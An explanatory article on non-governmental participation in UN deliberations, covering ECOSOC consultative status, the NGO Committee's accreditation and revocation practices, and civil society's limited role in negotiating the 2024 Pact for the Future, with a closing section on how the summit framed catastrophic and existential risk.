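# Non-governmental participation in UN deliberations on long-term risks and emerging technologies

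## How non-governmental groups get into UN meetings

Only the United Nations' 193 member states can adopt its decisions, including those on long-term and technological dangers, such as what governments owe to future generations, how to oversee artificial intelligence, how states should behave in cyberspace and which weapons to ban. Many others want a say, including non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which are charities, campaign groups and research institutes independent of any government. "Civil society" is a wider term that also includes unions, faith groups and community groups. "Stakeholder", the UN's widest term, also covers companies, academics and technical bodies. None of them can vote, and what they may do instead varies considerably from one meeting to the next.

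### Article 71 and consultative status

The UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, deals with NGOs only in Article 71. This article allows the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 states that coordinates the UN's economic, social and environmental work, to make "suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs on matters within its competence. ECOSOC can include national organisations after consulting the government concerned.

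ECOSOC's resolution 1996/31, *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), sets out the arrangements now in force. Articles 69 and 70 of the Charter let states outside the Council, and the UN's specialised agencies, participate in its debates without a vote. NGOs have a lesser role, consultation, and the Council called the distinction "fundamental". The Council wanted consultation to provide expert advice and to let organisations that represent important parts of public opinion express their views.

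An NGO with this standing recognition has "consultative status", which comes in three kinds.

| | General status | Special status | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Large membership bodies active in most of the Council's fields and in many countries | Groups with a known competence in a few of those fields | Groups able to make an occasional useful contribution |
| Agenda | Receives it and may propose items | Receives it | Receives it |
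| Attendance | Observer at public meetings of the Council and its commissions | The same | Meetings within its own field |
| Written statements circulated in full | Up to 2,000 words | Up to 500 words for the Council, 1,500 for its commissions | The same lengths as special status, by invitation |
| Speaking to the Council | One statement, if the Council approves | Only where no subsidiary body covers the group's field | No standing provision |
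| Speaking to commissions | Commission may consult it | Commission may consult it | On the Secretary-General's recommendation and at the commission's request |

A group with general status can propose an agenda item to one of the Council's commissions, but it must give 63 days' notice and win the agreement of two-thirds of the members voting.

There is no exact current count of NGOs with consultative status. In May 2025 the chief of the NGO Branch, the UN office that handles applications, put the number at nearly 6,500 (UN press release, *Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations*, 2025). A year later India's delegate spoke of "7,000 odd" NGOs at a committee meeting (UN transcript, 2026). The number can fall as well as rise, because groups with general or special status must send the UN a report every four years and many never do. In June 2025 the committee's report listed 204 organisations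 for a one-year suspension for this and 239 for withdrawal of their status (ECOSOC, 2025).

### One application, step by step

An applicant must have existed for at least two years and have a headquarters, a democratically adopted constitution and a way for its members to hold its leaders to account. Its money should come mainly from affiliates or individual members. A group funded in other ways, such as a research institute that relies on foundation grants, must explain why. If the applicant is a national group, its government may comment on the application, and the group may reply.

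An organization submits its application to the NGO Branch by 1 June for consideration the following year. The NGO Branch then passes it to the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations (the NGO Committee). ECOSOC elects the committee's 19 member states from regional groups for four-year terms. The committee normally meets in January and May. At the May 2026 session, the chair proposed one minute for each new application and two minutes for each one held over from earlier sessions.

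The committee's chair reads out the organisation's name and asks for comments. If nobody speaks, the committee recommends special status. If any delegate asks a question, the chair sends it to the organisation, and the committee postpones the application until it gets an answer, often at the next session. When the application comes up again, any delegate may ask another question.

The UN (2026) transcript of a meeting in late May shows how the procedure works. The chair had heard no comments on the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and was already proposing to recommend it when China's delegate asked whether it had branches abroad. At the same point in the Canadian Bar Association's application, the delegate asked about its participation in UN meetings in 2025. Another applicant had been waiting since 2018, and China's delegate asked for the number and nationalities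 of its members. When the chair pointed out that the application form already asks for this, the delegate answered that the membership might have changed in the nearly eight years since the group applied.

Resolution 1996/31 does not limit the number of rounds. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years before its admission in 2022, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*. A group of accredited NGOs described such deferrals as de facto rejections in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Joint statement at NGO Committee consultation with ECOSOC accredited NGOs*. That seems fair for the long cases, since a formal objection would at least give the applicant something to answer, and the resolution guarantees the chance to do so.

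States from more than one camp do this. In May 2025 the United States delegate asked the Chinese Doctors Association for its funding sources since its foundation, and China's delegate complained that a "certain member" kept putting difficult questions to groups from developing countries. But a few states ask a disproportionate share of the questions, according to counts by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva-based NGO that monitors the sessions in person. China, Pakistan and India asked nearly half of them in January 2026, and the United States asked none (ISHR, *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process*, 2026). The same three states asked more than half in May (ISHR, *UN NGO Committee resumed session*, 2026).

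The committee approved 214 of 618 applications in January and 90 of 463 in May. The approval rate for new applicants was 62% in January and 70% in May. For applications held over from earlier sessions, it was 17% in January and 5% in May, which ISHR calls a record low. Some gap is expected because the easy cases are approved the first time, leaving incomplete files and groups that some member dislikes. But once an organisation has been asked a question, it is now unlikely to be approved at any given session. In May the committee also closed 49 applications because the applicants had stopped replying, including two that had answered questions for more than eight years.

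Lack of money explains part of the backlog. The NGO Branch receives about 1,000 applications a year, five times as many as a decade earlier, and its chief said in 2025 that its staffing had not grown in that time. The committee lost a day of meetings in January 2026 because of the UN's cash shortage. In March the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs (VNGOC) and 125 other organisations sent the UN an open letter about the delays, summarised in VNGOC's *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026). They complained that groups that had sent complete responses were still deferred year after year, a problem that extra staff would not solve.

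The committee only makes recommendations, and ECOSOC grants the status. Democracy Without Borders reported in *Repressive states secure most seats on UN’s NGO Committee* that ECOSOC elected the committee's members for 2027 to 2030 on 8 April 2026. China and India keep their seats, and Pakistan leaves. According to CIVICUS Lens, 13 of the 19 incoming members severely restrict civil society at home.

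### The revocation of 2026

A group can also lose its consultative status under resolution 1996/31 for a pattern of acts contrary to the UN Charter (including "politically motivated acts" against member states), for being influenced by criminal money, or for making no useful contribution for three years. Withdrawals for unfiled reports are routine, but contested withdrawals are rare. The two cases in 2026 were the first such measures since 2021.

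On 26 January Algeria's delegate raised questions about two organisations. The delegate said that Il Cenacolo, based in Italy, did not appear on the Italian register of NGOs and had made politically motivated statements at the UN Human Rights Council. The delegate also alleged that CIRAC (its French initials), a Geneva group that promotes the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, sold UN entry passes and spoke on matters outside its expertise. Both groups sent some information. On 30 January Algeria called for the permanent withdrawal of Il Cenacolo's status and a one-year suspension for CIRAC. Switzerland's delegate, attending as an observer, asked for a postponement because CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning in French and members had no translation. Israel moved to adjourn the decision and lost. The committee then voted for both measures by 11 to 4, with one abstention and three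 members absent.

The recommendations reached ECOSOC on 10 June. Switzerland, speaking for itself and 35 other states, including Italy, objected to the procedure (Sweden Abroad, *Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment*, 2026). They said the two groups had received no clear written reasons and the committee had had only a few hours to read the groups' replies. Resolution 1996/31 requires written reasons and an opportunity to respond. Algeria's delegate answered that four days was the standard period, that the proceedings were on public webcast, and that none of the members who voted against had asked for clarification in the meantime (UN meeting transcript, 2026). The Council approved both measures without a vote. Il Cenacolo can reapply after three years.

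The procedural complaint looks stronger than the defence. Even if a four-day limit may be standard for a reply, it is hard to see how members could weigh an untranslated document on the day it arrived. The allegations may still have merit, and fraud with entry passes would be a serious abuse. Algeria's delegate has since pursued similar questions about four more organisations with status. In May, the delegate asked the UN Secretariat to investigate discrepancies in the lists of people who had represented some of them, including CIRAC.

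### Why status does not open every door

Article 71 applies only to ECOSOC. The Charter has no provision for NGOs in other areas of UN work, as SUNS (1996), a news bulletin on UN affairs, noted when the Council was revising its rules. On the day it adopted resolution 1996/31, the Council recommended in a separate decision (ECOSOC, 1996) that the General Assembly examine NGO participation across the UN. Thirty years later the Assembly, where all member states sit, still has no equivalent of resolution 1996/31.

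A summit of heads of government in New York is normally a meeting of the Assembly, which decides each time who may come. Talks on weapons take place either under the Assembly or under a particular treaty, whose member states adopt their own rules of procedure. Before they discuss the substance, states negotiate the "modalities", the UN term for rules on who may attend, speak and submit papers. States set these rules afresh each time, but they often let groups with consultative status register directly and require everyone else to apply for accreditation, which is permission to attend that one process.

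Resolution 1996/31 sets out how groups are accredited to large UN conferences. Groups with consultative status "shall as a rule be accredited". Others apply to the conference secretariat, states have 14 days to comment, and the applicant may respond. Once the preparatory committee takes up the secretariat's recommendations, it has 24 hours to decide. If it doesn't decide in that time, the group gets interim accreditation. In the NGO Committee, by contrast, delay works against the applicant.

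Many processes instead admit groups on a "non-objection basis". The organisers send states a list of applicants, and everyone on it gets in unless a state objects. The UN's crime congress in Abu Dhabi in April 2026 admitted NGOs without status this way, according to a notice in *Take Action*, the page of CoNGO, an association of NGOs that hold status. The rule's effect depends on whether the meeting as a whole can overrule an objection or a single state's objection is final. States have used objections to keep groups out of the UN's cyber security talks and have expelled observers from arms talks.

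### From the webcast to the delegation

"Participation" can mean anything from watching a video to sitting behind a country's nameplate. In rough ascending order, the forms are these:

1. Following a webcast. This takes no permission, but it does take a budget. The NGO Committee's own webcast in May 2026 ran on one-off money from another UN department.
2. Sending written input. For a group with status, the UN circulates the statement to Council members. Papers from NGOs at a conference do not normally become official documents.
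3. Holding a side event, a talk or panel around the edges of the official meeting. There can be a great many: the UN Statistical Commission's three-day session in March 2026 had 81. Delegates go if they care to.
4. Sitting in the room as an observer, which allows a group to hear who opposes what and to catch delegates in the corridor.
5. Speaking in a reserved slot. At the 2026 session of the Commission for Social Development NGO speakers had three minutes, or about 350 words, under the rules in UNDESA's *Request to be heard at the 2026 Commission for Social Development (CSocD64)*. Groups speaking for a network had priority, and anyone absent when called lost the turn.
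6. Speaking alongside states, in the same debate and on the same item. ECOSOC allows a version of this when it takes up an agenda item that an NGO with general status proposed: the group introduces the item, and the president may invite it to speak again during the discussion.
7. Seeing and commenting on drafts. No kind of consultative status brings a right to this. It depends on the diplomats in charge of the text, or on a friendly delegation that passes a copy along.
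8. Joining a national delegation. A government may appoint an academic or campaigner as an adviser, and other states do not have to approve the choice. The adviser can then enter meetings that are closed to observers, but is there for the government and under its instructions.
9. Serving as an expert. The UN or its member states appoint individuals to panels that assess evidence, and ECOSOC's commissions can also ask an NGO with special competence to prepare a study.

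The first six forms may change what a delegate knows or thinks, but the text changes only if a government then proposes it. Commenting on drafts brings a group closer to the decision because it can offer exact wording while the text is still open, though a state must adopt the suggestion as its own. Only membership of a delegation puts a person inside the negotiation, and that person gives up an independent voice in exchange. Experts control their own report, but states can ignore it. The Council stated the general principle for conferences in 1996, when it said that NGO participation, "while welcome, does not entail a negotiating role."

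### How states reach a decision

Access to formal UN meetings matters less when the negotiating happens elsewhere. UN bodies hold formal meetings, with interpreters and an official record, and informal ones, where diplomats go through a text line by line, usually without a public record and often without observers. Consultative status covers "public meetings", so it doesn't extend to closed informal sessions. By the time a text reaches a formal meeting, there may be little left to discuss. When the NGO Committee met on 5 June 2026 to adopt the report of its session, members had already settled the wording in informal consultations, and the only amendment in the UN (2026) transcript was the removal of a pair of quotation marks.

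UN bodies prefer to adopt texts by consensus, which means without a vote and without any state objecting. A text can therefore pass even if some states disagree with it. When the Council decided on Il Cenacolo, for example, 36 states criticised the process, but nobody asked for a vote, the president heard no objection, and Algeria's delegate welcomed an adoption "by consensus". States that dislike a text but will not block it can record their reservations before or after it is adopted.

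One state's power to block a decision depends on whether the body can vote when consensus fails. In the General Assembly, each state has one vote, most questions need a simple majority of those voting, and important ones need two-thirds, so a lone opponent can force a vote but cannot stop the text. Some bodies, including several that deal with weapons, decide only by consensus, so a single state can prevent any outcome. Algeria's delegate defended the 11 to 4 vote in the NGO Committee by saying that voting ensures "no member holds veto power". That is true of decisions to remove an organisation. On admissions, however, the committee habitually defers an application whenever a member has a question, so each of its 19 members has something close to a veto for as long as it keeps asking questions.

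Work on a declaration or similar text usually begins when two ambassadors are appointed as co-facilitators to draft it and lead the talks. In February 2026, for instance, ECOSOC's president chose the ambassadors of Sierra Leone and Albania to lead consultations on a ministerial declaration about sustainable development, according to *Co-facilitators for HLPF Ministerial Declaration announced* (2026) by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The co-facilitators gather views and may circulate an "elements paper", an outline of what the text could contain. They then produce the first full version, called the "zero draft". States propose additions and deletions, and the co-facilitators issue revisions named Rev. 1, Rev. 2 and so on. Outside groups have the best chance of influencing the text before the zero draft appears,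 when an idea can be included without any state having to make a concession. After that, a state must propose each change and the others must accept it.

When the co-facilitators think the text is nearly ready, they place it under a "silence procedure". They circulate it with a deadline, and it counts as agreed unless a state objects in time, which diplomats call breaking silence. In the 2026 review of how ECOSOC works, states discussed an elements paper in the spring, according to IISD's *Member States exchange views on ECOSOC HLPF review draft elements paper* (2026). IISD's *UNGA completes 2026 reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF* (2026) reports that several delegations later broke silence over particular paragraphs and the co-facilitators reworked them. The General Assembly adopted the result at a formal meeting on 24 July. A state needs only a letter to object at the silence stage, and an observer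 who has not seen the draft cannot tell which sentence it objected to.

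## The 2024 Summit of the Future: wide consultation, closed negotiation

World leaders met at UN headquarters in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024 for the Summit of the Future. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for such a meeting in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. The summit adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding text of 56 promised actions on development, security, technology, young people and the workings of the UN. It has two annexes, one on digital technology and one on future generations.

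The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, Antje Leendertse and Neville Gertze, co-facilitated the Pact. Outside organisations sent them hundreds of papers, spoke at several online consultations and brought more than 2,000 people to a conference in Nairobi, but the organisations could not attend the negotiations.

### The rules of 2022

States agreed the summit's rules two years ahead, in the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2022), resolution 76/307. They invited every NGO with consultative status. Other NGOs, universities and companies had to be on a list that the Assembly's president would draw up and send to states on a non-objection basis. The Assembly would then make the final decision on the list, so one state's objection would not necessarily keep a group out. The list had to include the proposed names as well as the final ones, and any state could ask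 for the general reason behind an objection. The Assembly made its decision in July 2024, in *Participation of non-governmental organizations, civil society organizations, academic institutions* (2024).

NGOs admitted to the summit had no right to address the main meeting. UN agencies and standing observers could speak there for three minutes if time allowed, but the resolution has no such provision for NGOs. NGOs could join the "interactive dialogues", discussions held in parallel with the leaders' speeches.

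The resolution is vague about the preparations, which mattered more. States "encouraged" major groups and other stakeholders to take part, but did not say whether these groups could watch the talks, see drafts or comment on them. (Major groups are the sectors, such as women, farmers and trade unions, through which the UN has organised outside participation since the Rio Earth Summit of 1992. Critics find the system rigid and hard on small organisations, according to Gassmann (2024) of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation.) The resolution is much more definite about the Pact, which states would agree "in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations".

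The vagueness caused trouble as early as 2023, before a preparatory ministerial meeting in New York. In *Civil Society Participation in the Ministerial Meeting* (2023), Access Now and 20 other groups told the co-facilitators that they could not find out how to get accreditation or who would choose the speakers. They asked for reserved time in the plenary and a public web page for written statements. The co-facilitators also consulted states and stakeholders separately. The United Nations list of their letters includes a meeting on the roadmap for states on 14 February 2023 and another for stakeholders the next day.

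### Five hundred papers and a closed first reading

The co-facilitators consulted stakeholders online on 13 December 2023 and accepted written proposals for the Pact until the end of that month. *The Summit of the Future Is a Rare Chance* (2024), an article for the news agency Inter Press Service by Mandeep Tiwana of the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, puts the number of proposals at over 400. IISD (2024) counted nearly 500, and Global Policy Forum (2024), an NGO that monitors the UN, counted more than 500.

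The UN posted the papers on a web page titled *Pact for the Future Zero Draft*. The contributors include Amnesty International, Microsoft, the International Organisation of Employers, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Helen Woodward Animal Center. Some papers had many co-signatories, including 177 for the one from Action on Smoking and Health. The UN added a disclaimer that the papers were not official documents.

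This was the most open stage, and it came at the right time, before there was a text to defend. But the co-facilitators released the zero draft on 26 January 2024, less than four weeks after the submission deadline, and they also had to work through submissions from about 80 states and groups of states. They told stakeholders in a letter that they could not include every issue (United Nations, 2024). Tiwana found that the draft mentioned civil society's role only once and said nothing about civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, speak out and protest.

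The co-facilitators presented the draft on 29 January in a webcast meeting. States then held their first reading in closed session from 6 to 9 February, according to Global Policy Forum's *Summit of the Future SOTF Process*. They also sent in written amendments, which the co-facilitators merged into a "compilation text" for the member states. Tiwana complained in April that there was little transparency about the negotiations, their records or these compilations. The problem is practical as well as one of principle, because an NGO that wants a sentence changed has to know which government opposes the change. If it can't see the amendments, it has to rely on a friendly diplomat to tell it.

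The order of events made this worse. Under the roadmap, which CADE's *Germany and Namibia, co-facilitators of the Summit of the Future* reproduces, states had until 12 February to submit amendments. Stakeholders got their consultation on 21 February, the day the second reading was due to start. The UN's list of letters, together with the roadmap, gives this picture for the year:

| Draft of the Pact | Date of the draft or its letter | Online consultation with stakeholders |
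|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 26 January | 21 February; invitation to another on 8 April |
| Rev. 1 | 14 May | 30 May |
| Rev. 2 | 17 July | Invitation on 18 July |
| Rev. 3 | 27 August, under silence procedure | None listed |
| Rev. 4 | 13 September, under silence procedure | None listed |

According to CIVICUS, the consultations took place in English and on New York time, which put people in Asia and Oceania at a disadvantage. Renzo Pomi, who represents Amnesty International at the UN, called them "a series of hasty statements, not a real dialogue" in the IPS interview *SUMMIT OF THE FUTURE* (2024).

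### The #UNmute appeal

In February 2024 more than 350 organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace and World Vision, signed a joint protest under the name #UNmute. IPS's *#UNmute* reports that they asked for designated seats for stakeholders in every phase of the summit process and a full review of how the UN deals with civil society. "We were never excluded a decade ago," said Ingo Ritz, the director of an anti-poverty coalition, referring to the time when states drew up the UN's development goals. Groups like Ritz's could then contribute in New York through the working group that drafted the goals.

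Pomi did not want to blame the co-facilitators, because all states had agreed the process and many of them think outsiders have no place in such discussions. Tiwana also called the co-facilitators' position unenviable and cited an example of the pressure on them, a February letter to a UN committee in which a handful of states led by Belarus questioned the legitimacy of civil society organisations. Pomi said the UN's financial crisis also limited participation, because it left no money for hybrid meetings, which people can join from home.

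A reasonable argument for closed talks is that diplomats can drop a position more easily when nobody outside is quoting them. A commentary in PassBlue (2024), a news site on UN affairs, argued instead that letting civil society in would build trust and help diplomats find common ground. The summit process offers a small test, because NGOs could observe the talks on the future generations annex but not those on the Pact or the digital annex. States reached agreement on all three, so the observers did not prevent a deal on that annex. But CIVICUS considered the open talks the least consequential of the three, and states may have opened them for that reason.

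### Nairobi, May 2024

The UN held a civil society conference in Nairobi on 9 and 10 May, in the middle of the negotiations. According to the co-chairs' summary in the United Nations' *ImPact for the Future Outcome Package* (2024), 2,158 civil society representatives attended, along with 317 officials from governments, the UN and other international organisations. Seventy per cent of participants were from Africa and 40% were under 35, a very different group from the staff of NGO offices around UN headquarters. The organisers put the conference together in nine weeks, and more than 3,600 civil society representatives registered. Tiwana had warned that barely a month between selection and opening day would be too little time for small organisations from poorer countries. Some larger organisations paid for others to come, and Save the Children brought children from six African countries.

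On the first day, after 38 workshops, speakers presented recommendations on each chapter of the text, and the six ambassadors in charge of the Pact and its annexes joined a discussion with the audience. Some recommendations, such as abolishing the Security Council veto, were far from anything states would agree to by consensus. Others were for better data on excluded groups or a clearer link between development and human rights.

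The co-chairs wrote that the session was meant to inform Rev. 1, but it probably could not have changed the draft much. The co-facilitators' letter announcing the presentation of Rev. 1 is dated 9 May, the conference's opening day, and the draft followed on 14 May. Most of it must have been written by then, and a few days would have allowed only minor changes.

The second day had a longer-lasting result, about 20 "ImPact Coalitions". These were voluntary networks on subjects such as artificial intelligence, future generations and the use of science in policy, and UN bodies and governments could join them too. The coalitions were meant to offer help to states that wanted to champion a proposal, instead of only presenting demands, which suits a process in which only states can amend a draft.

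One of these coalitions, the Health ImPACT Coalition, sent its *Analysis of the Zero Draft Rev.1 of the Pact for the Future* (2024) to the co-facilitators and member states on 27 May, the day before states began their next round of negotiations. The analysis suggested rewordings on behalf of more than 300 health groups, which had agreed them quickly, within two weeks of the draft's release. But delegations normally need instructions from their capitals before they can propose an amendment, so they had little time to act on the suggestions before the round began. The general consultation on Rev. 1, for which the co-facilitators' invitations appear in the United Nations' *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024), took place on 30 May, when the round was already under way.

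### One demand, draft by draft

NGOs wanted the Pact to improve their access to the UN, but the zero draft mentioned civil society only once. Rev. 1 went further, committing states to make the international system inclusive so that "a diverse range of actors beyond States" could participate. In Rev. 2, this phrase became "relevant stakeholders" (Surasky 2024).

"A diverse range" suggests breadth, while "relevant" means that somebody decides who is relevant, and at the UN that is usually the states. The adopted text narrows the wording again. The Association of World Citizens (2024), an NGO, quotes it as "participation of relevant stakeholders in appropriate formats" and calls it a partially open door. The last three words are missing from the quotations of Rev. 2, so they were probably added late. Another broad phrase survived in both Rev. 4, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024)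 of 13 September, and the adopted version, the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which have states acting "in partnership with all relevant stakeholders".

The adopted Pact also calls for "more structured, meaningful and inclusive engagement" of NGOs in consultative status. This is a gain for those NGOs over the zero draft, at least on paper, but it does nothing for groups stuck waiting for that status and leaves the NGO Committee's control over admission unchanged. Amnesty International had proposed abolishing the committee and having independent experts judge applications on merit, but Pomi predicted in July that the Pact would not include this.

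Other groups had asked for new institutions. Ten days before the summit, We The Peoples' *Open letter on the occasion of the Summit of the Future* (2024) pointed out that the draft had no specific measures on participation and offered four:

- a permanent citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lot
- a right for people worldwide to put an item on the General Assembly's agenda by collecting signatures
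- a parliamentary assembly
- a UN envoy for civil society

More than 150 organisations signed the letter, which quotes Rev. 2 although states had received Rev. 3 more than two weeks earlier. By that stage the co-facilitators were trying to finalise the text, and four new institutions had no realistic chance of being added.

Eva Wuchold of the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, concluded in *UN Summit of the Future* that early drafts stressed civil society engagement and the final text weakened it. This is true of the changes from Rev. 1 onwards, but the zero draft contained less on civil society engagement than either Rev. 1 or the final text. A fairer summary is that NGOs won a place in the text in the spring and states then hedged the wording.

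Some demands did better. Enyseh Teimory of the United Nations Association-UK, which campaigns for a more open choice of Secretary-General, was pleased with the Pact's language on that process and its encouragement of women candidates. Teimory added, in CIVICUS's *While the Pact for the Future has fallen short*, that some states had supported the cause more strongly than the text reflects. Jennifer Rauch of the feminist organisation Fòs Feminista told CIVICUS before the summit that the draft included many of the organisation's issues but that states had weakened the contentious ones. It is hard to say how much of this the NGOs caused, because the drafts show which words changed but not which state asked for the change or who had talked to that state.

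### The People's Pact

Civil society groups also wrote their own pact, the Coalition for the UN We Need's *People's Pact for the Future*. It recommends changes to the UN, based on online, regional and global consultations. The coalition says the pact took nearly two years of work and built on an interim version from March 2023. MAHB, an environmental network based at Stanford University, reports six months of deliberation with more than 2,000 participants, but this may refer only to the interim version.

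A parallel text can be bolder than an official one because it has no standing in the UN and its writers do not have to satisfy 193 governments. The International Environment Forum's *Summit of the Future* (2024), a report by an NGO that took part in events around the summit, found the People's Pact much more ambitious than the official pact, which had grown shorter and more general as governments deleted what they disliked.

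The People's Pact was more useful as a lobbying document. Its promoters presented it to the government and parliament of Germany, one of the two countries leading the drafting of the official Pact. Democracy Without Borders' *Ahead of UN Summit of the Future, civil society presents own proposals* reports that the coalition released it while governments were finishing the official text, too late to reshape it, though governments had had the interim version for more than a year. The work also gave the coalition lasting standing with the UN. After the summit, the coalition facilitated a UN online consultation on carrying out the official Pact, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Civil society speakers urge deeper change as UN pursues its "Future Pact"*.

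### Action Days and two passes each

On 20 and 21 September, immediately before the summit, Guterres convened "Action Days" at UN headquarters for governments, NGOs, companies, academics and young people. Any civil society group could register, with or without UN accreditation. Holding an official side event was harder. According to Pomi, it required two member states and one UN body as sponsors, as well as the support of a coalition of NGOs. *The Road through the Summit of the Future* (Coalition for the UN We Need, 2024), the programme of one such 75-minute event, lists Portugal, Kenya and the UN's communications department alongside many universities and NGOs.

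States had received the fourth revision of the Pact for the Future a week before the Action Days, so nothing on the programme was likely to change the text. The Association of World Citizens thought the two days were good for networking, "if not for 'action'".

Each accredited organisation could send two people to the summit. Sarah Strack, who directs Forus, a network of national NGO associations, wrote on 20 September that she had heard demand was so high that civil society representatives might be admitted on only one of the two days (Strack 2024, *Summit of the Future*). Many Forus members would have had to book intercontinental flights long before then. Wuchold later wrote that some organisations were restricted to one day, but the article misdates the summit, so it is not the strongest evidence.

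Those who got in could speak in the dialogues. IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists Comfort Ero, head of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflict, among those who introduced the discussion on peace and security. Ero regretted the weak language on how climate change leads to conflict. An anti-trafficking NGO, Asociația Eliberare, spoke in the same session. Both spoke after the Assembly had adopted the text.

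The UN's own account is much more positive. A United Nations (2024) presentation from October describes the Pact as "deeply enriched by thousands of stakeholders" and reports that over 4,000 people attended the summit, including heads of state. Teimory called civil society participation "a bright spot" and said more than 10,000 organisations had engaged through events such as the Action Days and the Nairobi conference, but also mentioned significant barriers. The figure of 10,000 is hard to reconcile with some 2,200 civil society representatives in Nairobi and hundreds more online, unless it counts the members of networks or most of the groups came only to the Action Days.

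The praise and the complaints mostly concern different things. The UN and Teimory praise how many people contributed, which was good by the standards of UN summits. #UNmute and Amnesty asked to be in the room when states agreed the wording, and were refused throughout.

### Russia's amendment and the vote

On the morning of 22 September, it was still unclear whether there would be a Pact. States had objected to successive drafts under the silence procedure. Guterres had three speeches ready, one for adoption, one for rejection and one for confusion, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

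According to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, argued that there was nothing to adopt, because the 2022 resolution required advance agreement by consensus and several delegations did not agree. He said that states had never sat down to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph, and that the co-facilitators alone had decided what went in. The NGOs had been making a similar complaint. Mexico's delegate replied to Vershinin that there had been many rounds of negotiation.

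Vershinin then introduced an amendment that would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a principle from the UN Charter. It would also have stressed that decisions at the UN are for governments to make, and it included a clause against duplicating work. In its news report, the United Nations (2024) described the amendment as playing down the role of civil society and business.

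The Assembly never voted on the amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved to take no action on it under rule 74 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, which lets any state propose to adjourn a debate. Two delegations may speak for such a motion and two against, and then the Assembly must vote on it immediately. Mexico and Cameroon spoke for the motion, and Venezuela and Belarus spoke against it. Venezuela's delegate wanted the UN's lawyers to explain what "agreed in advance" meant.

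The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. The African Group was not quite united behind its own motion, since Sudan opposed it and Algeria abstained. Another 28 member states, Venezuela among them, do not appear in the count at all. (IISD's report of the day has the 143 states voting against the amendment itself, which is a natural way to read the result but not what they voted on.)

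Once the Assembly had dealt with the amendment, the president asked whether it wished to adopt the Pact. Nobody objected, and the Pact passed without a vote. The UN has since described it as adopted by consensus.

Consensus meant that no state asked for a vote on the Pact, though at least seven had just shown that they were unhappy with how it was being adopted. Russia could have forced a vote and would presumably have lost heavily. In a body that can vote, a small minority has less power on the last day than in the months before, when the co-facilitators soften text that might provoke a public dispute. NGOs could not see that stage of the negotiations. Only governments could use the procedure that rescued the Pact, and it worked because the African states took the lead, which made it awkward for Russia to present the text as a Western imposition.

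States that disliked parts of the Pact could still put their reservations on record, and several did so in an October debate, which the UN summarised in *General Assembly Adopts Political Declaration on Antimicrobial Resistance*. The Russian minister, Vershinin, had already announced before the vote on 22 September that Russia would disassociate itself from the consensus if the amendment failed, especially on disarmament, the UN human rights office and the participation of NGOs.

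## How the Pact for the Future describes catastrophic and existential risk

Much of the summit's language about danger goes back to *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's report of September 2021. Member states had asked him for recommendations on the UN's future a year earlier, on its 75th anniversary. The Covid-19 pandemic was in its second year, and Guterres argued that governments should also prepare for worse, including existential threats. His examples were a biological attack, a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster and technology that had escaped ethical and legal control. The report also calls large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity, which stretches the term well beyond extinction or permanent collapse.

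Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, which would quickly bring together governments, UN bodies and other organisations in a complex global crisis, whatever its cause. It would not exist between crises. He also wanted a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years on the dangers member states should expect. The UN has since published a risk report, but negotiators dropped the Emergency Platform from the Pact.

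### What outside groups contributed

Organisations and scholars who study extreme risks were consulted at several points during this work. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, advised on *Our Common Agenda* as an outside expert. Global Issues' *The future of the UN* (2021), a news report, lists The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, among those who gave input. Their involvement shows that Guterres's office wanted their views, but not which passages they affected.

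The roles of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, are better documented. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council worked with both on a briefing note about hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. To prepare for the note, they commissioned two members of the Cambridge centre to review the research. The review was later published as Sundaram and Mani's *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

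In the *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), the Secretary-General's staff thank the Simon Institute and the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, for taking part in consultations and reviews. The foundation also addressed the summit's themes publicly in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024), which has chapters on civil society at the UN and on preparing for future shocks.

The Elders also campaigned publicly with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. More than 2,600 people signed the institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, which named the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI as threats to humanity. The signatories asked the leaders due to meet in New York for new arms control talks, a pandemic treaty, finance for clean energy and a start on global governance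 of AI. Guterres had used the idea of existential risk three years before, so the letter can't have introduced it to the UN.

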